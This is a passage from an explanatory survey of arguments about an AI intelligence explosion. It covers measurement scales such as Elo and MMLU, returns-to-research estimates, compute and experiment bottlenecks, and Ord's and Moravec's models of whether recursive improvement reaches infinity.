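Asterisk offers another explanation, based on a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues. American firms obtain at least as many patents per research dollar as in 1977, and about three times as many "breakthrough" patents, meaning ones unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but markets may have become worse at rewarding the firms that have them. This could explain slow growth across the economy, but it is less convincing for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured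 chip density rather than sales.

### Bottlenecks and local evidence

A process cannot go faster than its slowest necessary step allows. Suppose a new AI system takes 100 days to build, with 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for equipment. If AI makes the thinking and programming a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 10 days. Even if that work took no time at all, the project would be only ten times faster. Thorstad expects mines, factories and power stations to cause delays of this kind.

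Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the economy kept growing when one crop or another ran short. A better designer might not need the equipment at all. But every serious bottleneck would need a workaround like this, and a tenfold gain would be dangerous even if none were found.

Thorstad's remaining physical evidence is about current chips. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms wide, packing more of them together creates too much heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These facts show that Moore's law can't continue in its old form, but they are much weaker evidence of limits on computing in general. Forethought estimated that better technology could make computing about a million times more efficient.

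Thorstad also argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion generalise from too little evidence. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing to Alan Turing, but Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example conflates intelligence with skill at designing computers.

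In his 2014 book, Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. He gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low, for example just after the first successful brain emulation. Thorstad accepts that a new technology often improves quickly at first, but sees no reason to expect this to last until superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects returns from improving emulations to diminish.

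The same caution applies to sceptics. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the returns curve, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion. Weak returns now are some evidence against one, but later returns could be stronger.

### Elo and the two descriptions of chess

Thorstad's most direct argument is that intelligence rises slowly even when computing power rises fast. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. However, performance in chess and Go was measured in Elo points, which use a logarithmic scale.

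The system assumes that every player has a strength, and that one player's odds of beating another are the ratio of their strengths. (A draw counts as half a win.) If one player leads by *D* rating points, then

odds of winning = 10^(*D*/400)

A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10¹, or 10 to 1. A lead of 800 points gives 10², or 100 to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected share of points |
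|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A chess program that gains 50 rating points every year becomes a 10-to-1 favourite against its original version after eight years, and a 100-to-1 favourite after sixteen. Its rating rises linearly, but its strength, measured by those odds, grows exponentially, by 33% a year. Ord points out that papers often report only the linear rise. Both descriptions of the games are equally correct.

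The conversion also affects how ability seems to depend on computing power. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, it multiplies playing strength by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41. That is about the square root of 2, so strength grows roughly with the square root of computing power. This is less than proportional, as Thorstad says. But he concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power, and that doesn't follow on the strength scale, because the square root of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially.

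Thorstad asks anyone who rejects his measures to propose one that does grow exponentially. Playing strength does, but it may not be the measure that matters, because a 1,000-to-1 favourite is not obviously ten times as useful as a 100-to-1 favourite. Thorstad also notes that the best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who uses such a number to measure intelligence has to explain what the extra intelligence allows a machine to do.

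Ord notes that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Converting between the two scales therefore doesn't change whether there is a mathematical singularity, but it can change whether growth short of infinity is faster than exponential, which is the more practical question.

### Tests that run out of marks

Many AI tests report a percentage of correct answers, which can't rise above 100. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses scores on one of these tests, MMLU, as evidence of diminishing returns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. By El Louadi's figures, the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025.

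If a model's odds of answering a test question correctly tripled every year, the odds would grow at a constant exponential rate, but the yearly gains in its percentage score would still shrink as it approached 100%.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
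| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

MMLU had the same problem. The gain of 16.1 points matches the rise from GPT-3's 43.9% to the 60.0% that DeepMind's Gopher scored in 2021, which removed 29% of the wrong answers. A rise of 3.6 points from, say, 88% would remove 30% of the remaining wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so another gain of 16.1 points was impossible. The practical maximum may be below 100%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to a 2024 estimate by Aryo Gema and colleagues.

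Scores on a different test rose sharply at about the same time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had introduced a set of visual puzzles, later called ARC-AGI-1, that people solve easily without special knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on it in mid-2024, and the company's o3 reached 76% that December, or 88% with much more computing power. MMLU scores moved by only a few points in those months. Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025), so passing it shows only a minimum of ability. A fixed test measures progress well only while models' scores are well above zero and well below the maximum.

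El Louadi's other chart shows AI models improving smoothly since 2012, with no sudden acceleration. But its line combines the growth in computing power with a fixed rule for how much that power improves a model, so better algorithms that AI had helped to invent could not have changed its shape. The rise in spending is a real cost whichever test is used, although spending across a whole industry is only loosely connected to results on one exam.

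Saturation doesn't show that progress is continuing either. Developers tend to publish tests that current models fail and drop them once models pass, so we would see one test after another saturate at many different speeds of progress. Evidence about whether progress is continuing has to come from harder tests or from what the systems achieve outside tests.

### The case for a logarithmic scale

Some argue that the choice of scale is not arbitrary. On a typical AI test, the success rate plotted against the logarithm of effective compute follows a symmetrical S-curve, and the curves for different tests have roughly similar widths. The curves are lopsided and vary enormously in width when plotted against effective compute itself. The simpler pattern on the logarithmic scale is a reason to regard the logarithm of effective compute as the natural measure of intelligence.

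In many modern IQ tests, psychologists use the same kind of S-curve to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 50 IQ points on a typical question. For AI models, the same change on a typical test takes about ten times the effective compute. Matching the two suggests, very roughly, that each tenfold increase in effective compute is equivalent to 50 IQ points, though anything from 25 to 100 is plausible.

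With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, this would mean a steady gain of 50 points a year. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 10¹⁸ times more effective compute, the entire increase that Forethought estimated was possible from better software and chip technology combined. Forethought's largest figure, 10³², would add only 1,600 points. If recursive self-improvement compressed a thousandfold increase into a single year, the gain that year would be 150 points instead of 50.

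Such growth might still be disruptive. On a logarithmic scale such as Elo, the difference between two scores matters, not their ratio. If a 100-point lead is enough to outwit an opponent reliably, a machine with an IQ of 300 would beat one with an IQ of 200 as easily as the second machine would beat an average person, with an IQ of 100. Gaining a 100-point lead would take two years at 50 points a year, or one year at twice that pace.

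The exchange rate is weak because it assumes that questions separate AI models the way they separate people, but models have much more uneven abilities. Test designers also influence the width of the curves by choosing how varied the questions are. Nobody has the data to extend IQ much beyond 145, and people who differ by 50 points certainly don't differ tenfold in brain size. The S-curves are a good reason to plot test scores against the logarithm of compute, but they don't support claims about an IQ of 1,000.

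Chollet prefers to measure intelligence on a scale with a maximum. In a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", because a nearly perfect ball can hardly get rounder. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong.

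Efficiency can have a maximum, but a learner at that maximum can still acquire more skills with more experience and computing power, just as a bigger engine with more fuel does more work at the same efficiency. The ball comparison also doesn't show how close humans already are to that maximum. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless", and replies that the heat of a supernova is also finite.

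### What a change of scale cannot alter

A new scale gives different numbers to the same levels of ability, but it doesn't change the order in which machines reach those levels, the dates, or the labour, money and energy needed. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect the sceptics' claims about resources and delays. A recent doubling in chip density took 18 times as many researchers as one in the early 1970s, whether or not "harder" is the right word for it. A new scale also wouldn't shorten the construction of a factory that takes two years to build, or change how heat limits a chip.

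The claim that intelligence rises only in a straight line does not hold, because the same record can be exponential on another reasonable scale. Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score are even weaker evidence of diminishing returns. But supporters of an intelligence explosion cannot treat exponential growth on a scale they chose as proof either, and the proportionality thesis also depends on the choice of scale.

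Growing difficulty slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow faster. Spread over the 21 or so doublings in chip density between 1971 and 2014, the 18-fold increase means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. The number of human researchers didn't double each time chip density did, but the number of AI researchers running on those chips might, if factories could produce the new chips and someone paid for them. Thorstad is right that small increases in difficulty compound over many rounds, but if AI researchers improve the chips they run on, research effort compounds too, and his evidence doesn't show which would grow faster.

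## When AI research pays for its own acceleration (2025–2026)

When AI systems do AI research, each software improvement lets the same chips run more researchers. But it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and since 2025 several groups have tried to measure this.

Researchers have mostly studied a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive all the growth while the stock of chips stays fixed. This kind could start soonest because developers can use better software almost immediately, without waiting for new chip factories.

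Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the problem with an imaginary research field. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling.

| How quickly ideas get harder | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers | Months each doubling takes |
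|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the workforce grows | 2, 6, 18 … | 1, 2, 4 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … |
| At the same rate | 2, 4, 8 … | 1, 2, 4 … | 2, 2, 2 … |
| More slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 1, 2, 4 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … |

In the top row, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down. In the bottom row, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so progress speeds up and, in theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is compatible with an intelligence explosion, as long as difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

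### The research equation

Economists usually model research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

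(dA/dt)/A = δ·R^λ / A^β

The left side is now the percentage growth rate. If β = 0.5 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 29%.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A measure the efficiency of its software. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

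r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, r, is the returns to research: the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simpler equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so r > 1 exactly when p > 1.

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes one year. The formal limit is the date at which the equation gives an infinite value.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Formal limit |
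|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 4.7 years | about 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 years | about 15 years |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 111% | 16.7 years | none |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the strength of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. If λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the formal limit is about nine years away instead of 15.

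### Acceleration need not be sudden

In the middle row, software is about a thousand times more efficient after ten doublings, but progress is only twice as fast as at the start. It becomes ten times as fast after 13 years. People might not notice any acceleration in the first few years, since noisy data make it hard to distinguish a doubling time that shrinks by 7% with each doubling from a constant one. The formal limit is not a forecast because, as Ord points out, reaching it would require the rounds of improvement to shrink towards zero length.

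Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, nobody duplicates effort, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in ten months. If this pattern continues, the improvement passes a thousandfold after about four and a half years, three years sooner than in the accelerating case in the table's middle row. The starting pace can therefore matter more than r for a long time.

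Eth and Davidson expect a fast start because they estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that a much larger workforce might cut this to a month or two. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

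The condition about running costs may not hold at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency gains would soon reduce the computation needed, so this would probably only delay the jump in research labour.

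### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months while effort doubles every year, r is 1.5. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The figure for language models comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also estimated r for computer vision.

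| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.3–1.4 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

The last figure is a rough estimate. Eth and Davidson get it by dividing 28%, the yearly improvement of the median type of algorithm on large problems, by 7%, roughly the yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States. But few programmers work on new algorithms, and the number who do may have grown at a different rate. The figures for chess and vision rest on better data, though a count of researchers still doesn't measure how good they were.

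Eth and Davidson then raise the historical figures for r, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, because developers also improve finished models with better tools and extra training, and these gains multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They consider another doubling plausible because the data measure how efficiently AI does old tasks and miss most of its new abilities. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the past progress with a growing supply of chips, which an explosion driven only by software would not have.

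These adjustments are larger than most of the differences between fields, and they are judgements rather than measurements. The final range has 1 in the middle, so the evidence doesn't show whether growth would accelerate. Even if r is above 1, it can't stay there forever, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible on a given set of chips.

Davidson and Houlden simulated such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and varied the initial jump in speed and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They concluded that full automation of AI research would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. A "year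 of progress" here means a year at the recent rate, which came partly from extra chips, although the simulated explosion gets no extra chips.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of these inputs. One author said in an online discussion that the estimate came from interviews with people who guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's. The author agreed that the simulations should have used a much wider range, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

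In their review, Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, project a faster acceleration. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

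That result depends heavily on how fast progress is at the start. In the research equation with r = 1.2 and no duplicated effort, a tenfold speed-up within 18 months requires the first doubling to take about two months. If the first doubling took a year, the same speed-up would take more than eight years.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

So far the equation includes only labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

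How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises the computing power it uses per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort.

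The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and computing power doesn't. Labour and computing power have equal weight, and each row starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the research equation. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1. At exactly 1, labour's influence shrinks to its share of the research effort, so r has to exceed 2 if labour and computing power count equally. Below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They consider that implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

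They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. The elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted calculations, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted experiments close in size to the largest models. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

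The two answers differ because a calculation became much cheaper over the decade while a large experiment became more expensive. Over the same period, the companies' spending shifted from salaries towards computing. If computing is measured in calculations, this shift looks like substitution, because the companies bought so much more computing as its price fell that its share of their spending rose. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than salaries. The companies kept paying for such experiments anyway, which suggests that extra staff could not have replaced them.

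The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries and chip prices. They also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used one-third as much computing power as training. This assumption weakens the lower estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments at the same level every year.

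The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating chip prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the original, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The ceiling this implies might not matter in practice for a long time. With the equal weights used in the table, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research effort grow about 300-fold before reaching the ceiling, while an elasticity near zero would stop growth almost immediately.

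The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect AI researchers to use experiments better, by finding mistakes before a run starts, stopping the run as soon as the result is clear, and comparing each result with every earlier one. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for a finished model, need little computing power to test.

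Eth and Davidson also reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This may not be enough because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, the same algorithms also raise the effective size of the largest models, so the number of experiments near that size stays the same. Learning from experiments a thousand times smaller doesn't remove the bottleneck either, if the factor stays at a thousand. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. It is unclear how far they could improve, and Chan and colleagues say that only more data can settle the question.

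Explosive growth could also stall for lack of training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In AI research, systems can produce new data by trying changes and measuring the results, but biology often requires slower and more expensive tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds that growth could stall if there isn't enough computing power to run AI systems or if gains in research skill don't carry over to other abilities. In the note, which Whitfill co-wrote, METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

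### Why AI has to improve in two ways

The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible, and the same problem arises with millions of copies of a mediocre AI. His model therefore divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do.

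AI can then improve in two ways. It can become more capable, which means it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, which means it does more work on those tasks with the same computing power. Getting better at a task it can already do counts as efficiency in this model, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity can substitute for each other within a task.

Efficiency isn't enough without capability, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and every task is essential, research can speed up only tenfold, like the project held up by ten days of waiting for equipment. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, the ceiling is higher:

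maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α (alpha) is the automated share of tasks. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how well one research task can substitute for another, not how well computing power can substitute for labour. With σ = 0, the formula gives the tenfold limit. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold at 90% automation and 6-fold at 50%. Efficiency gains can't raise this limit, which increases only when AI learns new tasks.

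Greater capability can't sustain growth without greater efficiency, because the chips can do only so much work. If a company has 100 human researchers and its chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 more, its output can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, even if AI can do nearly every task. As AI learns new tasks, the same computing power is spread more thinly, so once output approaches that limit, growth slows as ideas get harder to find. In this model, rising efficiency increases the effective number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones.

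An explosion therefore needs two kinds of returns to be above 1:

- Efficiency returns (r_E) are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- Capability returns (r_C) are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Whichever is lower determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. An estimate of r for the standard equation is in effect an estimate of r_E, so a high value would not be enough for strong long-run acceleration if capability lagged behind.

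### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns (r_E) by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. He averages four measurements of efficiency growth and gets a continuous rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, so r_E = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The last column of the table shows r_E calculated from each measurement alone.

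| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Weight | r_E from this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run open models at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2-fold | ½ | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | ⅙ | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image-recognition models to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | ⅙ | 1.07 |
| Language models, without gains that depend on scale | 1.1-fold | ⅙ | 0.10 |

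Hans Gundlach and colleagues obtained the lowest figure by retraining old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a 2.6-fold gain depended on the scale of the models. If many innovations became valuable only because developers kept using more computing power, efficiency might improve much more slowly once the supply of computing power stopped growing. The lowest estimate may therefore deserve more than a sixth of the weight. But developers already train very large models, so a new method that works best at that scale could still help them.

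Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Using an estimate of how work is distributed between short and long tasks, he calculates that each doubling makes AI able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Combining these figures with staff growth gives r_C = 3.45.

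That looks well above 1, but the distribution of long tasks is estimated from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, r_C falls to about 1.4. It falls to a similar value if no research task can substitute for another, and to about 0.5 if both changes apply. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a research project may take months and begin with a poorly defined question.

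To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs. In 95% of them, r_E was between 0.45 and 2.52, and r_C was between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because r_E was lower than r_C in 80% of the simulations. In his central estimate, a drop of about 6% in efficiency returns would prevent an explosion, however quickly capability improved.

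Better data on efficiency would help most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how efficiency and the other inputs combine. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could measure this rate much better than outsiders can. The best public estimate relies on the prices of a few openly available models over about a year and a half, a shorter period than the one Tadepalli uses for staff growth.

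### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. Its 49% figure therefore rests on the assumption that neither holds research back. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, progress could slow even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. This is the model's most important omission, and correcting it would lower the share of simulations that explode.

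Other omissions could make an explosion more likely than the model implies. An AI that was much better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue might transform research, but in the model this only raises efficiency on one task. AI also never takes over the last human tasks in the model. If it did, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in Eth and Davidson's analysis. That condition holds in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations.

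The stock of chips would probably not stay fixed either. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors modelled automated research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The feedback loop would then include chip production, and with it the time needed to design chips and build factories.

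## How long each round of improvement takes, and how much work can be done in parallel (2026)

In the standard research equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, and there is no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In practice, developers have to build the improvement into a system, often by training a new model, and test it before it can help with the next one. In the summer of 2026, two authors examined what happens to an intelligence explosion without these two assumptions.

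### Rounds instead of a smooth curve

Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A similar loop forms when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

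The length of each round matters most for the claim that capability could go to infinity. In the smooth equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, capability becomes infinite in a finite time whenever p is above 1. If improvement comes in rounds, each round adds only a finite amount, so capability can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. That can't happen in a finite time if rounds never get shorter than some minimum length. For example, if every round takes a year, a decade contains only ten, and capability is still finite at the end, however large the gains become.

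Improvement can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The table shows the total time in years for three patterns in which the first round takes a year.

| Rounds completed | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Halving, but never below 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | just under 2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
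| 1 million | just under 2 | 14.4 | 50,000 |

In the first pattern, any number of rounds fits into two years. The simple form of Solomonoff's speed argument follows this pattern, because each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. In the second pattern, the rounds also shrink toward zero, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th round and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

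ΣTₙ = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΣΔAₙ = ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the second sum is finite, capability has a ceiling. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and together they raise capability past every level.

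Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ … years and each multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number within 25 months, but it never reaches infinity. In the other, the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Capability reaches infinity after about 100 years and seven months, but after 100 years it has gained only about 516 units. So whether a curve ever reaches infinity is a poor guide to how disruptive the growth would be.

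Falling doubling times don't settle the question either. Suppose that every round takes a year and that successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, like the series in the speed argument. But the generation time is still a year, and after four years capability has risen by a finite factor of 32,768.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

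Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had looked for the boundary between finite and infinite growth decades earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumed that computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. If computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. If it rose with the square of knowledge, growth reached infinity in a finite time. Moravec was surprised to find the boundary between two assumptions that both looked modest, and he couldn't solve the cases in between.

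Four years later, Moravec (2003) solved many of them in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He showed that any power above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, which gets later as the power approaches 1. Other formulas give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In the table, A starts at 1 and *t* is the time elapsed.

| Rate of growth, dA/dt | A at *t* = 1 | A at *t* = 2 | A at *t* = 3 | Reaches infinity |
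|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | never |
| A^1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 35 | at *t* = 10 |
| A(1 + ln A) | 5.6 | 595 | 194 million | never |
| A(1 + ln A)² | infinite | | | at *t* = 1 |

The third row is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithmic factor makes growth infinite in a finite time again. Moravec also found that multiplying by the logarithm of a logarithm, and so on, gives ever faster growth that stays finite. Ord shows that much the same boundary applies to rounds of improvement. For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, the *n*th round must be shorter than the first by a factor that grows slightly faster than *n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) and so on.

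Smooth equations produce this middle kind of growth only under narrow conditions. It might occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. But a slight increase in duplicated work or in the difficulty of ideas would prevent it. If improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, the conditions are broad, because gains that grow more than proportionally with capability then always produce this kind of growth. Ord therefore thinks an explosion that speeds up without heading for infinity is much more likely than earlier models implied.

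Improvement could still be very fast. If some measure of AI capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year, though still finite at every date. An economist used to the standard equation might look at the first three months and conclude that it was heading for infinity.

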